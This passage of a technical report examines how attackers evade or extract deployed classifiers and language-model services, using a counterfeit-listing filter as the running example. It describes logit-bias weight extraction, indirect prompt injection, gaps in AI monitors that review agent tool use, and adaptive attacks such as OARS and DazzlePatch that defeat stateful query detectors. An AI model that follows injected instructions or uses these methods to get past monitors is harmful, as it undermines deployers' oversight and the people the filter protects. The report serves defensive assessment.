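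Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this method to recover a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters. The extraction took less than an hour and about three million queries, or $3,000 at the price above. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed a step whose running time grew exponentially with network size. They demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and more than a million parameters.

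An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes, but the decision boundary still bends wherever it crosses a point where a unit switches on or off. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used the shape of these bends to recover nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units in four hidden layers. Earlier label-only attacks had recovered only four units.

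These networks are small and fully connected, whereas a ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and uses convolutions. The score-based method also needs very precise confidence values, which a service that rounds them does not provide. For a commercial image filter, an approximate copy or a well-chosen public model is a more realistic threat than exact recovery. The results still show that withholding scores cannot guarantee that the weights stay secret.

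### Products built on public models

When a vendor fine-tunes a public model, attackers already have access to part of the product. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) notes that organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it further on their own data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic proxy. If parts of the deployed model are public, the attacker can work on those parts directly.

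Suppose the vendor of the image filter keeps a public network g unchanged and trains only a small classifier h on top of it. The network turns a photograph into a list of features, and the classifier decides from the list:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The interface hides h, but anyone can download g. The seller therefore looks for a change δ that gives x, his photograph of the fake handbag, the same features as x₀, a photograph of a genuine one that the filter accepts. If g(x + δ) equals g(x₀), then f must give both pictures the same answer, whatever h contains. In practice he will only get the features close, which usually makes the attack less certain to work.

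Suppose the public part of the small classifier computes u = 8a + 3c and v = b, and the private part computes s = 0.1u − 0.5v − 0.02. The seller knows that the input (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) passes, and he can calculate its features, u = 1.4 and v = 0.6. Starting from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), he lowers a and c by 0.345 each and raises b by 0.4. His input now has the same features, so it gets the same score, −0.18, and passes without any trial queries. The largest change is 0.4, compared with the 0.25 he would have needed with full access. In this example, keeping the private part secret forces him to make a bigger change but does not stop him.

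Many vendors also adjust the public network. The public version is then a surrogate rather than an exact copy of part of the product, so the attack may fail. However, it belongs to the same family as the target, and surrogates of that kind worked best in *TransferBench*. That benchmark did not test commercial products fine-tuned from public models, so its results support the concern but do not show how often an attack on such a product would succeed. More extensive fine-tuning should make transfer less reliable, but a buyer would have to test the particular product to know by how much.

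Keeping the name of the base model secret offers limited protection. MITRE lists research papers and company blogs among the places attackers look for it. A seller can also prepare photographs using several popular models and upload one from each, or use a selection method such as FiT. Suya and colleagues caution that good public models are especially plentiful for images and may be scarcer in security-critical fields. A malware detector trained from scratch on private data gives an outsider less to start from than an image filter built on a popular download, even if both return only a label. A buyer therefore needs a contract that requires disclosure of the base model and which parts of it the vendor changed.

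## Language-model services

A public body could also build its counterfeit filter on a general-purpose language model, sending each listing to a hosted service with an instruction to reply "counterfeit" or "genuine". A seller of counterfeits then has little need for a surrogate, because he can open an account with the same provider and practise on the same model. He lacks only the public body's instruction, and he can try several guesses at it. How much he learns from each query depends on the provider's features, some of which reveal far more than the text of the reply.

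### Text and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a number, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ)], where l is the size of the vocabulary

The service then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The same listing can therefore get "counterfeit" on one attempt and "genuine" on the next, and the proportions over many attempts give an estimate of the model's confidence. If the probability of "counterfeit" is 70%, an estimate from 100 repeats has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,100 repeats.

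Some services return the log-probability of each token, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. If the service returns −0.357 for "counterfeit", the seller can calculate the 70% probability from a single query. A text service that returns log-probabilities is therefore a score interface. Attackers can't use finite differences because text changes in whole tokens, but they can still use random search.

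### Control over token weights

A service may also let customers add a number to a token's logit before the softmax. This setting, called logit bias, has ordinary uses, such as restricting replies to two permitted words. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, gives a range from −100 to 100. A value of −100 should ban the token, and a value of 100 should force the model to choose it.

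Logit bias and log-probabilities together expose tokens that would never appear in a reply. Suppose the service returns log-probabilities y for only the five most likely tokens, and the attacker wants to know about an unlikely token i. He adds a bias B that is large enough to lift i into the top five, and compares it with R, the token that was most likely without any bias:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

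If B is 10 and the service returns −0.127 for i and −2.127 for R, the logit of i minus the logit of R is 2 − 10 = −8. The softmax denominator cancels because it affects both log-probabilities equally. Each query covers four tokens besides R, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000.

### Recovering a layer of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method to recover weights from models that OpenAI was selling at the time. A language model ends with a matrix multiplication:

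logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model produces, and W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. Every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, an attacker can find its value.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two might return these logits for three prompts:

- (1, 2, 3, 0)
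- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (4, 3, 7, 5)

The third list is the sum of the first two. If every other prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, the width is two. For a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h lists. Rounding errors keep the lists from being exact combinations of each other, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and looks for a sharp drop in those contributions. The method came within one of the official width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

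The same decomposition yields W multiplied by an unknown square matrix. The attacker can't remove that matrix using logits alone, because a model with a different W and compensating changes elsewhere would produce the same logits.

| OpenAI model | Width | Price of finding the width | Price of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
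| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests, confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finding the width costs less because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The attacks take millions of queries, but a query can be as short as one input token and one output token.

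Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They estimated that collecting enough complete outputs from a model of that size would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. They also noticed that OpenAI's service gave slightly different answers to the same query, as if queries were spread across several copies of the model. With four copies, the cost with log-probabilities rises from $512 to $2,724, so this randomness makes the attack more expensive but does not stop it.

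If the service doesn't return log-probabilities, the attacker can use binary search to find the bias at which a token only just becomes the reply. The same method finds a decision boundary from labels. The best version by Carlini and colleagues adjusts many tokens at once and takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 with log-probabilities.

W is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, it holds 131 million of about 7 billion weights, less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning W. An attacker planning evasion would gain little beyond a clue to the model's size.

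The attack may help a seller more in choosing a surrogate. Finlayson and colleagues show that the set of outputs a model can produce is a signature that differs between models and changes even after small updates. If a product returns enough scores, a seller could use the signature to confirm which public model the vendor started from. A buyer could use it to check whether the vendor has replaced the model without notice, but would lose this check if the provider stopped returning log-probabilities.

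### How providers changed their interfaces

Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers do not describe the changes in detail, but compare them to the defences they propose. One proposal is to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would still serve some ordinary uses. Another is to refuse any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had taken a similar step in 2023 by stopping customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the reply.

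Some newer models return less information than older ones. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family, can reveal more. OpenAI's reference page includes a sample reply in which Sol returns two log-probabilities. The page also still describes logit bias and an option to request up to 20 log-probabilities per position.

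That sample has the model's reasoning switched off, which may matter because *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. OpenAI warns that support for settings differs between models, so the reference page does not show that any particular model accepts both logit bias and log-probabilities in one request. Microsoft documents both settings for its Azure service.

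Google added log-probabilities and then apparently withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The later evidence comes from customers on Google's forum:

- An earlier post, *Get logprobs at output token level*, describes a daily limit on such requests for Gemini 1.5, which its author hit after three calls.
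- In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reports that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began to reject requests that had worked until that day.
- *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* adds Gemini 3.6 Flash to the models that return none, and notes that the older 2.5 Flash still does.
- According to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a newer Google interface leaves out the relevant fields altogether.

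These posts are weaker evidence than a statement from Google, and in one of them the poster asks Google to clarify its position. A buyer should ask the vendor which model and interface the product uses, and test the settings on that combination.

### Fixed starts and reasoning traces

Some services let the customer write a prefill, the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefills for skipping introductory remarks and enforcing a format. An attacker with his own account can use a prefill to get cleaner measurements. If he writes "The verdict is", the next token is likely to be the verdict, and he can compare its probability across many versions of a listing. Because the customer controls how the reply opens, a deployer can't rely on the model's opening words as a safeguard.

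Anthropic has since removed prefill from its newer models. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the AI-agent software maker Agno, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request with a prefill returns an error on models that do not support the feature.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The seller could learn from a full reasoning trace which detail of a listing aroused suspicion, much as they could from an explanation feature. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this reasoning for models such as o3 and o4-mini, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*.

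Anyone who runs an open-weight model gets the complete reasoning trace and has to decide who may see it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers who use its open models not to show the trace to end users, partly because it can reveal rules from the developer's instructions. For example, if a seller sees in the trace that prices below a certain level count as suspicious, he can avoid breaking that rule by raising his price.

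### Embeddings and fine-tuning

An embedding service turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Deployers use embeddings for search and as input to their own small classifiers. A product built on such a classifier again has the form f(x) = h(g(x)), where h is the private classifier and g is the shared network. Nobody outside the provider can download g, but the seller can buy its exact output for any text.

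Suppose an accepted listing has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the seller's listing has (1, 0). Their cosine similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, is 0.60. The seller rewords his description and gets (0.8, 0.6), which raises the similarity to 0.96. He can measure this progress without sending anything to the filter. The filter may still reject a listing that closely matches an accepted one, and without the weights of g he has to find the right wording by trial and error.

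With fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a copy of a model on them and hosts it without releasing the weights. If the vendor of a filter fine-tuned a hosted model, the seller could fine-tune the same base model on listings he has labelled himself and practise evading the filter on that copy. He would have only query access to his copy, but it would be closely related to the filter.

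OpenAI is closing this route for most customers. In May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never used its self-service fine-tuning from starting, and in July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A vendor whose product depends on one of these fine-tuned models will then have to move it to another model, which may expose different settings from those the buyer assessed.

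### Reports of blocked requests

Providers often run a separate filter over prompts and replies. When OpenAI's filter removes part of a reply, the service gives "content_filter" as the reason the text ended. Since June 2026, customers can also request moderation results with each reply, including a verdict and a score for every category of forbidden content, separately for the prompt and the reply.

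A deployer can use the filter's scores to set its own thresholds and study mistakes. An attacker with an account also gets a score interface to the filter, and learns whether the prompt or the reply triggered it. Even a service that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" provides a label-only interface, which can be enough to search for inputs that the filter accepts.

End users see only what the deployer passes on. The deployer can show the same neutral message whatever the cause of a rejection, though the rejection may still arrive sooner if the service blocks the request at once than if it writes a reply first. OpenAI also asks deployers to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user so that it can detect people who break its rules. The identifier supports stateful detection within one deployer's product, but it does not help the deployer notice a seller who practises attacks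 through his own account.

When a service sends a reply piece by piece, an eavesdropper on the network may learn something about its content from the size of each piece, even if the traffic is encrypted. OpenAI adds random characters to even out the sizes, but customers can switch this off to save bandwidth.

### Indirect prompt injection

Unlike the attacks described so far, indirect prompt injection does not require the seller to query the model, so he needs no account. He puts instructions to the model in a document, email or web page that he can influence and waits for the deployer's system to fetch and read it.

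The attack works because of how an application prepares its request to the model:

1. The developer writes the standing instructions, such as "Decide whether this listing is counterfeit."
2. The application fetches the material for the task, here the seller's description and perhaps a web page that the description links to.
3. It joins the two and sends them to the model as a single sequence of tokens.
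4. The model continues the sequence. It may follow a sentence in the description that reads like an instruction, such as a request to treat the listing as verified.

For this kind of evasion attack, the seller needs testing data control but not query access. The perturbation doesn't have to be small, because the model may read the fetched page before any person does. A similar attack is possible when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, but there the victim is the user, who made an innocent request.

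Ordinary software can often keep commands and data in separate channels. A language model receives both as tokens, so the developer can only mark which is which and hope that the model has learned in training to follow the marks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), a warning from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes this as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models integrated into applications.

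### The BSI's guidance

In November 2025 the BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. Unlike NIST, the BSI uses "evasion" for attacks on language models. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the intended readers include developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities.

The BSI describes an attack by its goal, its mechanism, any obfuscation, its entry point, the component it targets and the attacker's position, according to an abstract in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). This helps when examining a product because these details can differ for each channel. The counterfeit filter's entry points include the description that the seller types into the shop's form, text in a photograph, customer reviews and any outside page that the model opens. The seller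 completely controls the first two. Anyone with a customer account can write a review, including a rival who wants the filter to flag genuine goods.

The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes a BSI guide that covers hidden instructions in websites, emails and code files. The guide's countermeasures include technical filters, secure prompt design and organisational protections. In the article, the BSI warns that even leading providers struggle to defend against these attacks.

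ayedo's *BSI*, a summary by an IT company, names three measures from the baseline that the BSI suggests as a starting point:

- **Model action privilege minimisation** gives the model only the permissions that its task requires.
- **Structured prompts** keep the developer's instructions and the fetched material in clearly marked parts of the request.
- **Labels and reasoning of data and action** appears to mean that the system marks where data came from and has the model justify what it does with them.

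The choice of measures beyond the baseline depends on the use, the available resources and the risk the organisation accepts. The BSI provides a checklist for making this choice. Structured prompts and labels make an injection less likely to succeed. Limiting permissions reduces what a successful injection can do, but does not affect how likely it is to succeed.

### Why permissions determine the harm

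The same sentence in a listing can have very different consequences depending on what the deployer lets the model do:

| What the model may do | Worst result of a successful injection |
|---|---|
| Read one listing and return one of two words | A fake handbag stays on sale |
| Also read investigation files and write messages to sellers | The seller receives evidence about himself or other people |
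| Also remove any listing in the shop | Competitors' genuine goods disappear |
| Propose removals that an official must approve | Genuine goods disappear if the official approves without checking |

A leak requires both access to confidential material and a way to send it out. A model that can open web addresses of its own choosing can send text out without a messaging tool. It can put confidential text into an address, and whoever runs that site can read the text in the server's log.

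Attackers can also repeat their attempts. Suppose a better filter cuts a hypothetical injection's success rate from 5% to 1%. If the attempts are independent, a seller who posts 100 listings still has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 99% before. Removing one dangerous permission can help more than this fivefold improvement, because a model that can't read investigation files can't disclose them, however many times an attacker tries.

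This has become more pressing as providers connect models to more tools. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a tunnel linking its products to customers' private servers, and gave its hosted agents a browser. The customer's application handles website-access approvals and sign-in, so the deployer still decides how much the agent can access.

OpenAI also offers automatic review, in which a model approves or denies an agent's requests to use tools. The reviewing model assesses the intent and risk of the conversation. Because the conversation may contain the attacker's text, the reviewer is not fully independent of the model it supervises. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI adds monitoring that can stop a conversation. The monitoring doesn't pause the agent at each step, so the agent could send an email or delete a file before a check finishes.

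The public body can avoid most of this with the counterfeit filter, because the model needs to read only one listing and return "counterfeit" or "genuine". Ordinary software can reject any other reply, record the result and queue flagged listings for an official. An injection could still make the model accept a fake, but it could not give the model access to another seller's listing or an investigation file.

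## What restricting the interface achieves

A filter that can answer only "counterfeit" or "genuine" limits the damage from an injection, but the seller still learns something from each answer. The deployer can reveal less, delay the answers, limit how often the seller can submit photographs, or monitor the submissions for suspicious patterns. These measures make it harder to find altered photographs that fool the model, but such photographs still exist because the model itself hasn't changed.

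### Hiding, rounding and adding noise to scores

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guidance document for organisations that run AI systems, advises that interfaces return only the minimum data a task requires. This is meant to guard against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data. Following the advice also removes the signal that guides score-based evasion attacks. Suya and colleagues found that withholding every score makes attacks with a limited number of queries much less successful.

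Rounding the scores does less. If the service running the three-feature classifier rounds to one decimal place, the four scores that revealed the weights (0.40, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.59) become 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The same equations then give weights of (0.8, −0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). All three signs are still right, so the sign method produces the same evasive input. This example suggests that Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) are too optimistic when they remark in passing, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them.

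The attacker was a little lucky with those inputs, and rounding does hurt methods that rely on tiny trial changes. Raising feature a by 0.01 moves the score by 0.008, which rounding removes. Random search makes much larger changes, and the rounded score often still shows which ones help. Rounding probably works best on a neural network that gives its top answer nearly 100% confidence, because most early trials would then return the same rounded number.

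An attacker can average out random noise by repeating queries. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score, the average of 100 answers to the same query has a standard error of 0.01. Repeating each of Square Attack's 73 queries 100 times would raise the price from 7 cents to $7.30. The service could return the same noise whenever it receives the same image, but the attacker could then change one pixel slightly to get new noise. Noise also has no effect on label-only attacks unless it changes some decisions, in which case it will flag some honest sellers at random.

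Staff use confidence scores to decide which listings to check first and where to set the threshold. A deployer can show the scores to staff and only the decision to sellers. Customers of a hosted service may not have that choice, because the provider can withdraw the scores. Providers have withdrawn log-probabilities that some customers relied on.

### Rate limits, identity checks and delays

A rate limit reduces the number of answers an attacker gets but not the information in each one. With a limit of 100 uploads a day, an average Square Attack on a ResNet-50 would finish within a day, and RayS would need four days for its 328 queries. The targeted attack that took 11,550 queries would last almost four months, and estimating one full gradient would take more than eight years. Rate limits therefore stop the older, less efficient attacks but barely slow the best ones. They also obstruct honest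 dealers who list hundreds of items a day.

An attacker can get around a limit by opening more accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, measured how many accounts it takes to defeat OSD, an early detector that bans an account for sending too many similar images. They first used about 50 queries and one extra account to find out how the defence worked, and then ran ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Nearly every attack succeeded, with Square Attack needing an average of two accounts, SurFree (a label-only attack) three and HopSkipJump 21.

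Identity checks make each of those accounts harder to get. A seller could probably borrow a second identity from a relative, but 21 verified identities would be much harder to find. The checks matter more in a shop that suspends accounts for rejected pictures, because each flagged query then brings the seller closer to losing an account that is hard to replace. The checks also take up honest sellers' time and require them to hand over personal data.

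Delaying decisions slows an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next query. Square Attack's queries have to run one after another, so if the shop took a day to announce each decision, 73 queries would take 73 days. The delay would slow HopSkipJump less, because it can send 100 trial images together and get all the answers a day later. A seller could also work on 30 photographs at once. The total delay therefore depends on the number of rounds in an attack, which may be far smaller than the number of queries. Eykholt and colleagues ask how much time an attacker loses when he has only indirect feedback, but they do not measure it. Honest sellers would lose a day of sales unless the shop published listings before checking them, in which case fakes would be on sale for a day.

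### How stateful detection works

Query attacks send many slightly different versions of the same picture, and ordinary customers rarely do. Stateful detection looks for this pattern:

1. Reduce each new query to a fingerprint.
2. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
3. Add it to the store.
4. If it is too close to an earlier one, reject the query or ban the account.
5. Otherwise, run the model and return the answer.

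Blacklight, the best-known detector, builds its fingerprints from hashes, short codes that normally change completely if the data changes at all. It first rounds the colour values in steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, so that a small alteration usually leaves the rounded picture the same. It then hashes many short runs of pixels and keeps 50 of the hashes. Blacklight rejects a query if roughly half of its hashes match those of an earlier one. It keeps all customers' fingerprints in one store, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

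Blacklight reported that none of the attacks it tested succeeded. Because the store of query fingerprints can't grow forever, the paper proposed emptying it once a day, and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

### Attacks designed for the detector

Feng and colleagues confirmed that ordinary attacks fail against Blacklight. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query helped only Square Attack, and only slightly. They then noticed that an attacker can learn from a rejection that two pictures were too similar. Their method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), uses this information in two stages. The attacker first tries changes of different sizes to find the smallest that the detector usually accepts. He then runs the attack with changes of that size, drawing a new trial image whenever the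 detector rejects one.

These results are for Blacklight on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success, unmodified | Success with random rotation, shift and zoom | Success with OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (scores, targeted) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
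| Square Attack (scores, untargeted) | 0% | 25% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree (labels, untargeted) | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump (labels, targeted) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack (labels, untargeted) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Changing Blacklight's settings raised the number of queries the attacks needed but did not stop them. Feng and colleagues put the price of the extra queries at $1 to $18. More recently, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reported a randomised label-only attack that Blacklight never detected.

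Three newer detectors were claimed to resist OARS completely. GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before, QPA groups similar queries into graphs, and AdvQDet compares images with a neural network trained to recognise altered copies. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, led from Birmingham City University) tested all three against an attacker who sees the model's scores.

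GWAD failed against the ordinary Square Attack. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 63.8% of the time with a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, and over 99% of the time with 0.05. GWAD's developers had limited changes by Euclidean distance instead, and most of the successful images with the smaller budget also met that limit.

AdvQDet was much harder to beat. It recognised OARS within three queries and let none of those attacks succeed. Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, which hides the similarity between queries:

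1. Cut out the centre of the target photograph, about half its area.
2. Place it inside a different unrelated picture for every query.
3. Run Square Attack on the centre, using only the answers to queries that the detector missed.
4. Continue after the first wrong answer until the model is confident in it.
5. Put the original border back and submit the photograph.

The fourth step gives the attack a margin, because otherwise restoring the border may restore the correct answer. If a run fails, the attacker waits for the detector to empty its store and starts again from a different random point. The table shows cumulative success against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 700 queries per run. In the last column, the defender also randomly crops and resizes every query, which removes part of the false border.

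| Budget | Runs | Square Attack with many squares | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

A budget of 0.09 allows a shift of 23 steps per colour value, nearly three times the usual 8, so the last row makes the attack look stronger than it would at the usual budget. AdvQDet flagged about 41% of the queries in the first DazzlePatch run, or about 280 per photograph. An attacker who lost an account after every seven flagged queries would go through 40 accounts per photograph, so the detector could still help a deployer who suspends accounts.

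QPA gave less warning. In the first run with a budget of 0.05, DazzlePatch succeeded on 34.5% of photographs while QPA flagged only 2.6% of the queries, about 18 per photograph. By the fifteenth run, with the budget raised to 0.09, its success rate had reached 87.5%. QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so an attacker who waited for this between runs could complete 15 runs in about two weeks.

### When honest queries look alike

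A detector that treats similarity as suspicious will also flag customers whose pictures are naturally similar. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and found no false matches. However, when Lee and colleagues tested it on stills from fixed cameras with its recommended settings, it flagged all 100 harmless sequences in one test and 96 of 100 in another. After they tuned it to avoid false alarms, it flagged none of the harmless sequences but caught only 53 and 41 of 100 real attacks.

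AdvQDet has similar trouble with traffic signs. In tests by Ali and colleagues, it raised false alarms on 91% of signs for a speed limit of 30. A stricter similarity threshold reduced this to 32%. A false alarm can give a customer a wrong answer rather than just a delay, because AdvQDet responds to a suspected attack by returning the answer it gave to the most similar earlier image.

The similarity among shop photographs could be anywhere between that of landmark photographs and that of camera stills. An honest dealer may photograph 50 handbags on the same table, and several dealers may use the same manufacturer's picture.

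Lee and colleagues use a second check to try to separate the two kinds of similarity. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence scores tend to follow a pattern over time, while the scores of camera stills should vary independently. In both tests, their detector flagged all the attack sequences and none of the harmless ones, but so far only its developers have tested it. The second check also runs only after 15 similar queries, and half of the successful Square Attacks on a ResNet-50 in the original experiments needed 11 or fewer.

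### Keeping the attacker away from the model

Eykholt and colleagues compare an attack on a monitored model to guessing a password. People expect a login page to limit guesses, but in most research on evasion, the attacker has unlimited queries and the model must withstand them alone. All 31 evasion defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library, either change the model or filter its inputs.

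To show what monitoring adds, they ran 100 Square Attacks on each of two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded, after an average of 63 queries against the ordinary model and 72 against the adversarially trained one. They then added Blacklight with a memory of the last 50 queries, and counted an attack as successful only if it avoided detection. With Blacklight, 24 of the 100 attacks succeeded against the ordinary model and 13 of the 100 against the adversarially trained one.

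The attacker could improve his chances by sending innocent images between attack rounds. Inserting 35 rounds of them raised his wins against the adversarially trained model from 13 to 23, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps brought success close to 100%. But he has to guess the length of the detector's memory, and a wrong guess may alert the deployer. A store that covers a whole day would force him to send far more innocent images. The experiment did not include OARS, so it tests monitoring only against an attacker who has not studied the detector.

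For some systems, Eykholt and colleagues recommend removing the public query route. A hospital's detector for improper record access or a company's network malware scanner doesn't need to accept queries from outsiders. An online shop can't remove the route, because every listing is a query, but it can refuse to let sellers test photographs before posting them. Closing the route does not stop transfer attacks. Eykholt and colleagues also concede that where a public route must exist, monitoring can only slow an active attacker, who could send innocent queries to train a copy of the model and attack that instead.

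### The case against relying on secrecy

Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. The history of defences that hid the gradient is a strong argument for designing machine-learning defences the same way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They also developed techniques to get around each type of hidden gradient.

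*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the three types:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random, so each gradient calculation gives a different result.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** The defence runs the network's output back through a network many times, until the gradient becomes uselessly large or small.

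Suppose the vendor of the three-feature classifier rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it. A tiny change to (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the sign method can't use it to choose a direction. But (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) still scores −0.08 and passes. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out of the gradient calculation and find this input at once. If the vendor instead changes inputs randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

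Hidden gradients are hard to rule out from test results alone. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a strong warning sign when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that researchers have turned five such signs into a standard test, and warn that a defence can pass it even when its apparent strength comes from hidden gradients. They found this problem in defences that inject noise into the network.

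The broken defences failed against attackers who had the model. Closing the query route is worthwhile because it keeps many attackers from getting the model, but the protection ends if somebody leaks the weights or finds a good surrogate. Deployers who know how the model performs against an attacker with full access can treat the restrictions as extra protection. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the system's security depends on keeping the model secret.

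### Robustness in the model itself

Adversarial training leaves fewer input changes that fool the model, and it keeps working after a leak. In a separate test by Eykholt and colleagues, Square Attack cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 93.07% to 42.67%, but the adversarially trained one's only from 82.60% to 81.32%. This is hard to reconcile with their monitoring experiment, in which every unmonitored attack on the same kind of model succeeded with the same stated budget. Perhaps the changes in that experiment added up over repeated rounds. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy for honest users by about ten percentage points.

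Adversarial training is tested against known attacks, and a better one may appear. A certificate proves that no change within a given distance can alter the model's answer. For the small classifier, if each feature may move by up to 0.1, the score of (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) stays between 0.24 and 0.56, so the classifier will flag the input whatever the attacker does. The same holds for any limit below 0.25. Interval bound propagation extends this calculation through the layers of a neural network, but it takes too much time and memory for large models.

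Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. The service adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified Euclidean radius as:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

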